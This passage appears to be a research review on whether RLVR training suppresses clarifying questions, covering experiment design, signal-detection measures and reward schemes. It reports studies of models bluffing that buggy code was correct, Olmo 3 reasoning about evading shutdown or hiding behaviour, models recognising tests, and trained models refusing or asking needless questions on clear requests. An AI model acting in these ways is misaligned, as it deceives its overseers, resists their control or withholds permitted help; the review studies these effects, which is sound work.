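The researcher should write these predictions down before training and measure the copies throughout, because a behaviour can move one way and then back. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used GRPO to train models to judge, for example, whether a short program was correct. The model was always rewarded for answering "correct", even if it was bluffing about a buggy program, but it was rewarded for answering "buggy" only if it also gave an input that exposed the bug. Even when the rewards favoured honesty, some runs first shifted towards bluffing, almost completely on code, before they recovered. The correct programs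 caused this temporary drop in honesty by teaching the model to say "correct", and the drop ended once the model had settled on its verdict for those programs.

Clear tasks could have the same effect on clarifying questions. They encourage the model to act immediately, so even the copy with a user might ask fewer questions at first. A researcher who ended the experiment at that point would report a suppression that further training would have reversed.

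Bottman and Oblomkov also used a control that would be useful here, a "lottery" that rewarded the honest verdict at random, with the same average reward as at the start. On one set of logic puzzles, all four runs with the real check recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty, while all four lottery runs collapsed. A lottery for the copy with a user would reward questions at random, regardless of what the model did with the answers. If asking rose just as much under the lottery, the model would have learned only that questions are rewarded.

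### Matching reinforcement learning with SFT

The closest precedent for the SFT comparison is a study of a different side effect. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied whether RLVR makes a model's written reasoning harder for others to follow. They trained each of three small base models separately with SFT and with a variant of GRPO, using the same school maths problems, and repeated every combination with five random seeds, for 30 runs.

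SFT made two of the models more accurate than RLVR did. Llama, for example, reached 32% with SFT and 23% with RLVR. Differences in reasoning could therefore have come from the difference in accuracy, so Sullivan and Koller also picked the checkpoint from each SFT run whose accuracy was closest to the RLVR run with the same seed. For Qwen, which was more accurate with RLVR, they picked an earlier RLVR checkpoint instead. They then gave other models part of the reasoning and measured how often those models correctly guessed the answer it was leading to.

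Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after SFT, even after matching for accuracy. Qwen showed practically no difference. The researchers attribute this to how much each model had to learn. Qwen often solved the problems before training and mainly had to learn to stop after its answer, while the other two had to find new ways of solving them. This explanation is plausible but not firmly established, because Qwen was the only model that could often solve the problems beforehand. A study that used only Qwen would have missed the difference, so an experiment on clarifying questions needs at least two or three starting models.

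A test for clarifying questions would need to match checkpoints on more than the 128 problems Sullivan and Koller used. A score of 23% on 128 problems has a standard error of almost four percentage points, so checkpoints with equal scores could differ noticeably in skill. The SFT data would also need to change, because their SFT runs imitated solutions from the dataset, while their RLVR runs learned from text the model had written itself. The SFT examples could instead be correct solutions sampled from the starting checkpoint, so that both copies would learn from similar text.

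### Measuring asking with pairs of tasks

Every test task should come in a clear and an unclear version. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 such pairs for agents in *AgentAbstain*. The two versions in each pair differ by a single change to the request, the data or the available tools. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts on the clear version and holds back on the unclear one, so an agent that always acts scores 0, as does one that always refuses. *AgentAbstain* counts both refusing and asking a question as holding back, so a study of clarifying questions would have to label the two separately.

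The pairs also make it possible to separate a model's ability to tell unclear tasks from clear ones from its willingness to ask. Psychologists do this with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of unclear tasks on which the model asks and F the share of clear ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is −1.28. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)).

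A higher sensitivity, d′, means the model is better at telling clear tasks from unclear ones, and a higher criterion, c, means it is more reluctant to ask. The table shows three possible results on clear tasks when training halves the starting checkpoint's ask rate on unclear ones.

| | Asks on unclear tasks | Asks on clear tasks | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 |
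| After, hardly any needless questions | 20% | 1% | 1.48 | 1.58 |
| After, some needless questions | 20% | 3% | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| After, as many needless questions as before | 20% | 10% | 0.44 | 1.06 |

The model that asks on only 1% of clear tasks has become better at telling clear tasks from unclear ones, but it still asks less. If its sensitivity had risen to 1.48 with no change in the criterion, it would have asked on 49% of unclear tasks. A developer could fix this model by making it more willing to ask. The model that still asks on 10% of clear tasks has mostly lost the ability to tell which tasks need a question, so making it more willing to ask would mainly add needless questions.

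Released models show similar patterns. Liu and colleagues found that d′ rose from 1.37 in GPT-5.4 to 1.78 in GPT-5.5, while c rose from 0.13 to 0.47, so the newer model was better at recognising when to hold back but also more inclined to act. From DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro, d′ barely changed (1.27 to 1.32) and c rose from 0.49 to 0.76. Training that rewards action would produce this pattern, as the researchers say, but the developers also changed much else between those releases.

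Sensitivity and criterion can also change separately under controlled conditions. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) shifted the criterion of several models by adding a fixed direction to their internal activations. They then trained models to imitate their own shifted copies, which moved the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity. They also warn that a criterion calculated from yes-or-no labels depends on the benchmark's mix of examples. Values of c should therefore be compared only when they come from the same test set, such as two checkpoints tested on the same pairs.

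A model may detect a gap in a request and still not ask about it, so even d′ can understate how well it detects gaps. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared the answers of base and post-trained models with the results of probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal states. The task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The probes separated the two well but the models' answers didn't, and on average post-training made the answers worse. A probe for incomplete requests could similarly show whether RLVR removes a model's recognition of gaps or only its use of that recognition.

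### How many tasks and how many runs

Suppose RLVR lowers the ask rate on unclear tasks from 20% to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, with different tasks for each checkpoint, the number of tasks needed per checkpoint is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.20 − 0.12)² ≈ 325.

Giving both checkpoints the same tasks can reduce this number, because only tasks on which they behave differently provide information about the change. If the model asks only before training on 10% of tasks and only after training on 2%, about 145 tasks are enough. If its behaviour on a task before training doesn't predict its behaviour afterwards, using the same tasks doesn't reduce the number needed.

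Random variation between runs reduces the benefit of pairing. Liu and colleagues ran two models three times on the same tasks. GPT-5.5's result changed at least once on 16% of the tasks that called for holding back, and Kimi K2.5's changed on 37%. Running every task several times and averaging the results would reduce the effect of this variation.

The signal detection measures need more data than the ask rate. With 325 tasks of each kind, a 1% ask rate on clear tasks means about three questions. The rise in d′ from 1.03 to 1.48 would then have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.95, so it could be due to chance. The rise in c would still be unmistakable. Detecting that rise in d′ with 80% power would take around 770 tasks of each kind.

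If the model never asks on clear tasks, d′ is infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds half a question to the count and one task to the total. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) also uses it. The corrected d′ depends on the number of tasks. A model that asks on 20% of unclear tasks and on no clear ones gets a d′ of 2.1 with 325 tasks of each kind but 1.5 with 50, so every checkpoint needs to be tested on the same number of tasks.

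Testing on more tasks can't make up for too few training runs, because it only measures each trained model more precisely. Three of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs with the same model and reward ranged from 20% to 47% honest. With five seeds for each kind of training, an eight-point difference is easy to detect if ask rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of three points. If the standard deviation is six points, the experiment would need about ten seeds for each kind. Even with five, four kinds of training require 20 runs for each starting model.

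### Cheaper tests on public checkpoints

Anyone can use public checkpoints to compare how often a model asks clarifying questions before and after RLVR, without training a model. Besides Tülu 3 8B, *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists checkpoints from SFT through preference optimisation to the final version for four sizes of OLMo 2 and for Olmo 3. The right comparison is between the last checkpoint before RLVR and the final one, because starting from SFT would also include the effect of preference optimisation.

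Olmo 3 can be studied in more detail because its release includes checkpoints from individual steps of RLVR (Ai2, *Model Card for Olmo 3 Think*). In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used 13 of them to track how often the 7B model's responses showed reasoning such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The rate was 25% after SFT and 38% after preference optimisation. It reached 46% at step 200 of RLVR, then fell to 12% in the final model. The figures are rough because there were only 76 test prompts (the interval at step 200 runs from 34% to 58%), but a researcher who had stopped at step 200 would have concluded that RLVR raised the rate rather than lowered it.

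*Olmo 3.1 7B Think* makes it possible to test whether more RLVR has more effect. It is the 7B model trained for another 1,850 steps on the same data with the same recipe. If RLVR suppresses questions, the ask rate should fall during the first round and probably again in the second, unless it has already reached zero.

None of this can isolate the effect of training with RLVR on clear tasks. Most recipes have had only one public run, so we can't tell how much results vary by chance between seeds. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) studied how well OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 checkpoints remember details in a prompt. They call such comparisons observational because the comparisons don't isolate the effect of one training objective. They also found that accuracy at recalling which of ten items belonged to which name fell from 59% to 51% in an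 Olmo 3 model trained by reinforcement learning on code. A model that loses track of details in the prompt might ask fewer questions for that reason alone.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes about 100,000 reinforcement learning examples in maths, coding, instruction following and general chat. The chat examples include ambiguous requests from real users, and some rewards measure general quality rather than correctness. A change in how often the model asks clarifying questions could come from those examples.

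Checkpoint selection can also confound the comparison. *Tulu 3* (2024) evaluated the 8B model every 100 steps and released the checkpoint that did best overall on a maths benchmark and an instruction-following benchmark. The published model therefore reflects the effects of both RLVR and this selection.

Earlier training can change what the RLVR stage does. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how varied Olmo 3 models' answers were. Reinforcement learning slightly increased variety in the version trained to reason at length and slightly reduced it in the ordinary version, although both used the same method. They also studied models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which avoids the influence of SFT. But these models are a poor test for clarifying questions, because a pretrained model rarely asks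 users anything.

Rerunning an open recipe with one change is a middle option between these comparisons and the full experiment. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) accompanies a release of the OLMo 2 weights, data, code and recipes. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) used such materials to repeat the 1B model's post-training, including two stages of RLVR, for a treated model and a matched control. A researcher could likewise train two copies and add unclear tasks, with or without a user, to the RLVR stage of only one.

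### What could mislead the experiment

The wording of the prompt can have a larger effect than training. Liu and colleagues added one sentence telling agents they could ask a clarifying question or decline if an important detail was unclear. DeepSeek V4 Pro's criterion fell from 0.76 to 0.38, a bigger change than between V3.2 and V4 Pro. A test prompt that invites questions may therefore hide suppression that would affect ordinary users. The researcher should test every checkpoint with and without an invitation, in wording that did not appear in any copy's training.

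The experiment also needs at least two harnesses, because an effect of RLVR that appears in only one might reflect the model's familiarity with that software. When Liu and colleagues moved Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic's harness to OpenClaw, it held back correctly on 92% of the tasks that called for it, up from 79%, though the service that ran the model also changed. GPT-5.5's behavior hardly changed with a different harness.

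Training with a simulated user can make asking too rewarding. In the Ask2Decide experiments, people often left out a fact that a simulated user would have supplied. A copy trained with a perfectly cooperative user might learn to ask one vague question and wait for everything it needs. The test should use a different simulated user from the one in training, and this user should sometimes answer "I don't know". The test should also include a smaller number of sessions with real people.

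A judge that miscounts clarifying questions can make a fall in their rate harder to detect. Suppose a judge recognises 85% of real clarifying questions and wrongly finds one in 5% of the other responses. A true fall from 20% to 12% then looks like a fall from 21% to 14.6%, and detecting it takes about 555 tasks instead of 325. The problem is worse if the judge's accuracy changes as training changes the model's style. In the study by Alparslan and colleagues, two judges agreed on 55% of responses at step 200 but on 88% at the end. People should check a sample of responses from every checkpoint without knowing which checkpoint each response came from.

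That study also limited responses to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), while Ai2 recommends allowing up to 32,768 for the same model. A reasoning model may reach the lower limit before it finishes reasoning. A test of clarifying questions would then count it as not having asked, so a checkpoint that reasons longer would appear to ask less.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Heidari and colleagues, cited by Laubrock, found that a model represented whether it was being evaluated even before post-training, and that SFT strengthened this representation. cbai-eval-awareness's *OLMo-3-32B SFT* is a public replication of the first 100 steps of Olmo 3's SFT, made so that researchers can trace when the model begins to mention being tested. An obviously incomplete puzzle may prompt a question because it looks like a trick. Realistic requests with gaps that appear only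 during the work would reduce this risk. The researcher can also count how often each checkpoint's reasoning mentions a test.

The hardest problem is model size, because twenty runs are affordable with a model of one to eight billion parameters but not with a frontier model. Dong and colleagues tested how well 44 open models judged whether an action was warranted, and found that sensitivity rose with size within a family. The criterion depended more on the particular model, and two 24-billion-parameter releases of Mistral Small fell on opposite sides of neutral. Given its lower sensitivity, a small model may be too poor at spotting gaps to show what RLVR does to a model that spots them easily. Repeating the experiment at two or three sizes would show whether the effect grows or shrinks, but only a developer could test it at the scale of the assistants people use.

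## Rewards that teach models to ask

Researchers have used automatic rewards to teach models of up to 32 billion parameters to ask clarifying questions, scoring the questions, the user's replies or the final result. Their success doesn't show that ordinary benchmark training suppressed asking, because a model could learn to ask from these rewards whether it had lost the habit or never had it.

### A reward for each gap found

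Trinh and colleagues turned HiL-Bench, whose tasks each have three to five planted gaps, into a training environment. Ask-F1 gives only one score at the end of a long task, so they split it into smaller rewards. The agent gets 0.3 for a question that targets a gap and loses 0.1 for one that is irrelevant or repeats a question already resolved. At the end, it also gets a reward equal to the share of gaps it found.

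Suppose a task has five gaps. An agent that finds four of them with five questions earns 4 × 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.8, or 1.9. An agent that needs 50 questions to find the same four earns −2.6, one that asks a single good question earns 0.5, and one that asks nothing earns 0. Finding a new gap adds 0.5 in total, so asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a one in six chance of finding one. The reward doesn't depend on whether the agent completes the task.

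Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 32B separately on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, then tested each version on 30 new tasks of each kind. In both domains, the trained model asked more relevant questions, found more of the gaps and passed more tasks. Training in either domain also helped in the other, though less. They conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it can't resolve alone.

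The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so the model could have improved in both domains partly by learning that the question tool is always worth using. It must have learned more than that, since its questions also became more relevant. But the experiment can't show whether the model would avoid asking questions when a request is clear. The test sets are also small, so one task changes a pass rate by 3.3 percentage points.

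### Questions that matter and that users can answer

HiL-Bench has an answer for every gap planted in its tasks. Real users can't answer every question, and some of the answers they could give would make little difference. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) therefore designed a reward that considers both whether a user can answer a question and how much the answer would help. They used it to train CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that only writes questions. A simulated user answers them, and a separate coding agent then tries to fix the software.

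To find out which information matters most, the researchers removed different kinds of information from bug reports and ran the coding agent on 700 incomplete versions. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error information, such as the text of an error message, had the strongest association with success, although the uncertainty ranges for the different kinds overlapped. The researchers also compared questions that could be answered from the original report with questions that couldn't. For example, a user can say which Python version they have, but probably not which version would be optimal.

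CLARITI's reward is the average of four scores between 0 and 1:

- the share of questions that the request hasn't already answered;
- the share that are neither generic nor repetitive;
- the share that the user can answer;
- the average importance of the information they ask for.

A set of questions that fails an early check earns nothing and skips the later checks. The order matters because the user can easily answer a question that the request already answers, so such a question would otherwise score well on answerability. The researchers didn't reward successful repairs directly because the coding agent would have had to attempt a repair of up to 30 steps for every set of questions.

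After SFT on 3,000 examples, they trained the model with GRPO on another 1,000 issues. The table gives the results on 250 test issues from other software projects.

| | Issues resolved | Questions per issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| SFT only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| Reward without answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Reward without importance | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
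| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Complete issue, no questions needed | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI resolved about as many issues as GPT-5, only three more of the 250, while asking 41% fewer questions. It closed 75% of the gap between asking nothing and having the complete issue, compared with 69% for GPT-5. It also asked about error information more often, in 26% of its questions compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

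The version trained without the answerability score did barely better than asking no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues take this to mean that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent by filling its context with useless material. GPT-5 nano is a counterexample, because it resolved 29.6% of the issues even though it asked twice as many questions and the same share of them (34%) was answerable. The version trained without the score probably asked worse questions in other ways.

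The argument for weighting questions by importance also relies on inconsistent figures. Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the details people most often omit are not the ones that matter most. The text of their paper reports that error information is missing from 33% of underspecified issues, but their table reports 65%. If the table is right, error information is both the most important kind and the one people omit most often. The weighting may still help, since CLARITI resolved 12 more issues than the version trained without weighting.

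Even after training, the original issue contained answers to only 37% of CLARITI's questions. A real user might know more than they wrote down, or less. CLARITI also struggled to notice gaps when doing so required a deep understanding of the code, and GPT-5 handled those cases better. CLARITI asks all its questions before the work begins, so it can't ask about anything the coding agent discovers later.

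### A reward for what the reply adds

CLARITI's reward depends on predictions about whether a question will be useful. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measure what the model gains from the user's reply. Their method, CIGAsk, gives each question a reward in proportion to

log P(right answer, given the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply).

The probabilities come from a copy of the model that stays fixed during training. In one example, a user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. If the model asks "Which period are you asking about?" and the reply raises the probability of the right figure from 0.5 to 0.95, the gain is 0.64. If it asks "Could you provide more context?", the user only repeats the request and the gain is about zero.

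The comparison removes the reply but keeps the question, so it measures how informative the reply was. It doesn't show whether the model should have answered immediately. CIGAsk therefore adds a second reward based on labels that say which queries are ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, and loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous query or for asking about a clear one. It gets 0 for answering a clear query directly.

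The table shows what each reward contributed when the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions about financial tables. The answer score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the wording of the final answer matches that of the correct answer.

| | Answer score | Asks about ambiguous queries | Asks about clear queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
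| Reward for the final answer | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Final answer and gain from the reply | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Final answer and ambiguity labels | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Rewarding only the final answer slightly increased asking, because a simulated user could reply. This agrees with the arithmetic for GRPO, in which asking can score higher than guessing when someone answers. But the model started with an ask rate of zero, so it produced few questions for the training to reinforce. Most of the overall increase in asking came from the ambiguity labels, which a developer wouldn't have for ordinary user requests. Li and colleagues suggest estimating ambiguity from how much a model's own sampled answers differ, but that would miss ambiguous queries that the model consistently interprets the same way.

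Rewarding the gain from the reply made questions more useful. A 3B model trained without this reward, but still rewarded for asking, asked about as often as the full version. However, it didn't learn to benefit from its questions, and its answers after asking scored close to zero.

Without the ambiguity labels, about twice as many of the 7B model's questions failed. Sometimes it wrote a question and then answered it before the user could reply. Other times it restated the query without asking anything.

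Two models trained with GRPO had similar problems. Bose and colleagues' model asked fixed lists of questions whatever the user said, and in one run from *When to Ask, When to Answer*, the model stopped asking second questions. Scoring each reply separately can help, because training can then reward only the useful questions in a conversation.

Even scoring each reply can work less well if the scoring model changes along with the model that asks. When Li and colleagues scored replies with the model in training instead of a frozen copy, the answer score fell to 0.607, and the model asked clarifying questions for only 23% of ambiguous queries. Each of their results comes from a single training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

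### Looking further ahead in preference optimisation

Preference optimisation can also account for the user's reply, which raters don't see when they judge each response in isolation. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, simulate the turns that follow a response and use the outcome to label which response is better. *CollabLLM* (2025) also scores a response by the conversation that follows it.

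In the folder example, suppose that 70% of users want the old reports archived and 30% want them deleted. If the model archives them without asking, it satisfies only the first group. If it asks first and uses the answer, it can satisfy both, so a label based on the later conversation can favour the question. Li and colleagues point out that such labels are binary. The model learns which of two responses did better but not by how much, so a question that prevents a disaster can get the same label as one that saves the user a small correction.

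### Ranking questions against other responses

A developer can also decide in advance which kinds of response are best, an approach that *Ask, Condition or Abstain* calls ACA-RL. The table applies its rewards to the dog owner who needs a prednisone dose at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't say what the dog weighs.

| Response | Example | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask | "How much does your dog weigh?" | 1.0 |
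| Give a conditional answer | "5 mg for each kilogram it weighs." | 0.6 |
| Abstain | "I can't work that out without its weight." | 0.3 |
| State an assumption and answer | "Assuming it weighs 20 kg, give 100 mg." | −0.3 |
| Guess silently | "Give 100 mg." | −1.0 |

This ranking is debatable. An owner who knows the dog's weight can use the conditional answer immediately, whereas the question requires another message. The ranking also always penalises stating an assumption. That makes sense for a drug dose, but when an agent is archiving files, acting on an assumption and telling the user can be better than asking.

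The researchers made 120,000 training problems by removing or altering a necessary condition in maths and logic problems. They used a mixture in which about 30% of the problems were incomplete. On a separate set of 274 incomplete problems, they gave each response points based on its type and averaged the points into a behaviour score. Qwen3 8B scored 51.7 with ACA-RL, compared with 48.7 for a version trained to say "I don't know".

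Abstention appeared early in training, while conditional answers and questions became common more gradually. A developer who stopped training too soon could get a model that mostly refuses. In shorter runs, increasing the share of incomplete problems from 10% to 50% raised the behaviour score from 28.3 to 53.2 but lowered accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems from 92.5% to 82.1%.

No user replies to the model's questions in ACA-RL, so the model can't learn to use the answers. The same five categories determine the training reward and the test score, so the three-point lead over the "I don't know" version partly reflects the researchers' view of which responses are best. The lead might disappear if abstaining were scored as highly as asking.

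One of the comparison runs, which used reinforcement learning on solvable problems only, bears on whether ordinary training suppresses asking. The behaviour score fell from 22.8 to 8.7 for Qwen3 8B and from 29.2 to 5.3 for Qwen3 14B, but rose from 3.3 to 6.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. On two other sets of unanswerable problems, Qwen3 8B's behaviour score fell sharply, while a separate score for abstention rose slightly on one (from 72.6 to 74.1) and more clearly on the other (from 45.8 to 52.1). Neither measure isolates clarifying questions, so the run does not show whether the models asked less.

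A conditional answer covers every possible weight. When a request has only a few readings, a model can list an answer for each. Berant and colleagues' system loses reward for each question and for length, so it has an incentive to list the answers when they are few and short.

Li and colleagues compare CIGAsk with Berant and colleagues' system on the questions about financial tables, using Gemma 2 9B as the base model for both. CIGAsk asked a clarifying question for 81.3% of ambiguous queries, and the other system did so for 42.9%. A model that can list several answers has less need to ask, so the lower rate isn't necessarily a fault. The answer scores were closer, at 0.774 and 0.726. The two teams used different test procedures.

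Liang and colleagues reward their model, Abstain-R1, for explaining what information is missing, but don't require it to ask a question. On an unanswerable problem, the model receives 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly identifies the missing information. On a solvable problem, it receives 1 for a correct answer and loses 1 for saying "I don't know".

Suppose the model would solve half of the solvable problems. It should then abstain only when it is more than 83% sure that a problem is unanswerable, or more than 60% sure if it can identify what is missing. The reward therefore encourages the model to abstain more readily when it can identify the missing information. Doing so is close to asking a clarifying question, but the training gives the model no practice at continuing after receiving the missing information.

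### The price of needless questions

Rewards for asking can make a model ask questions even when the user's request is already clear. In *When and What to Ask*, the reward changes on the last turn. Before then, the model loses 2 points for answering and 0.8 for a question that targets none of the missing details. It gains 0.8 for asking about some of the missing details and 1 for asking about all of them. On the last turn, it gains 1 for a correct answer, loses 1 for a wrong answer and loses 2 for asking another question.

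Training with this reward raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on incomplete questions from 33.2% to 61.5%, compared with 49.1% for a model prompted to ask before answering. Qwen obtained every missing detail before 67.9% of its answers, up from 21.4%. However, its accuracy on complete medical exam questions also rose, from 65.3% to 93.6%. Learning to ask doesn't easily explain such a large gain on questions with no missing details, so the accuracy figures warrant some caution.

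The model also started to question clear requests. In one test set, the share of clear tasks it answered directly fell from 100% before training to 62.5% afterwards. A version trained to correct false claims in the user's message answered only 50% directly. All the reported shares are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight clear tasks.

As written, the reward encourages this behaviour because it penalises any answer before the last turn, even if the user has already explained everything. The training conversations also started from incomplete or misleading queries, so the model had no clear requests from which to learn when not to ask. The version trained on false claims went further, asking at least one redundant question in 46.3% of conversations on test queries containing such claims.

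*Pause or Fabricate?* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIL, a training method that discourages needless questions by including complete problems, which make up half of the training set, and by deducting 2 points when the model asks for information it doesn't need. On an incomplete problem, the model earns 0.3 points for reporting the gap immediately, and this reward halves with each attempt it makes to answer first. It then earns 0.7 points for solving the problem once it has the missing information.

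They trained four small models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. The 1.5-billion-parameter model eventually solved 61.6% of incomplete school maths problems, compared with 31.6% after supervised fine-tuning on the same data and 21.0% with a prompt warning that information might be missing. On an equal mix of complete and incomplete problems, it identified 86% of the incomplete ones, up from 42% before training. When it reported that information was missing, it was right 96% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems also rose, from 52.0% to 69.7%.

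This reward still encourages the model too strongly to try an answer first. The model loses only 0.15 if it tries to answer an incomplete problem and reports the gap on the next turn, but it loses 2 if it asks about a complete one. To earn the most, it should ask first only when it puts the chance that something is missing above 93%. A rejected attempt at a maths problem does no harm, but in the folder example the first attempt could delete the files.

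CIGAsk's rewards favour asking much more. On an ambiguous query, the label-based reward is 0.6 higher for asking than for not asking, while on a clear query it is only 0.3 lower. Based on that part of the reward alone, asking has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of ambiguity is above one third. About 16% of the queries in the financial data are ambiguous, so at the rates in the table, roughly three in five of the queries that the 7B model asked about were clear.

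The reward values don't fully determine how often a model asks needless questions. When Li and colleagues applied the same CIGAsk recipe to Gemma 2 9B, the model asked clarifying questions on only 3.1% of clear queries. A developer would need to measure the rate of needless questions for each starting model instead of relying on a threshold calculated from the reward.

### Cooperative users and small models

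In these experiments, any user was played by a program or a language model. In GRIL, the simplest version, the model writes "insufficient information" in place of an answer, and if the problem is incomplete, the training environment supplies the missing sentence. A model can therefore learn when to stop without learning what to ask. HiL-Bench requires a specific question but then returns exactly the missing detail. Training with users who don't know the answer, misunderstand the question or change their minds would teach a model different habits.

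The quality of the simulated user can determine whether training works. Li and colleagues trained CIGAsk with three simulated users and checked two of them on eight ambiguous queries. A 7B model's replies matched the user's real intention in all eight cases, but a 3B model's did so in only one. For example, when asked "Which expense?", the 3B model answered research and development, although the user meant selling and administrative costs. The assistant trained with the 3B model learned to ask clarifying questions on only 46% of ambiguous queries, compared with 86% for the one trained with the 7B model. Asking so rarely would be a bad habit with real people who answer reliably.

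Training with a helpful simulated user can still improve how a model copes with a less helpful one. Qiu and colleagues tested their models with replies that mixed the missing information with irrelevant chat. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 12.8% before training to 47.2% after. When the user answered only "I don't know" or "Don't ask me", success meant stopping without making up an answer, and the rate rose from 62.5% to 86.7%. Such replies are far simpler than those of a person who gives half an answer or rejects a plan without saying why.

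None of these experiments trained a frontier model. The largest model was Qwen3 32B, and the others had 14 billion parameters or fewer. A frontier model that already notices most gaps in a user's request might need only a small reward for asking about them, and a larger reward could mainly add needless questions.
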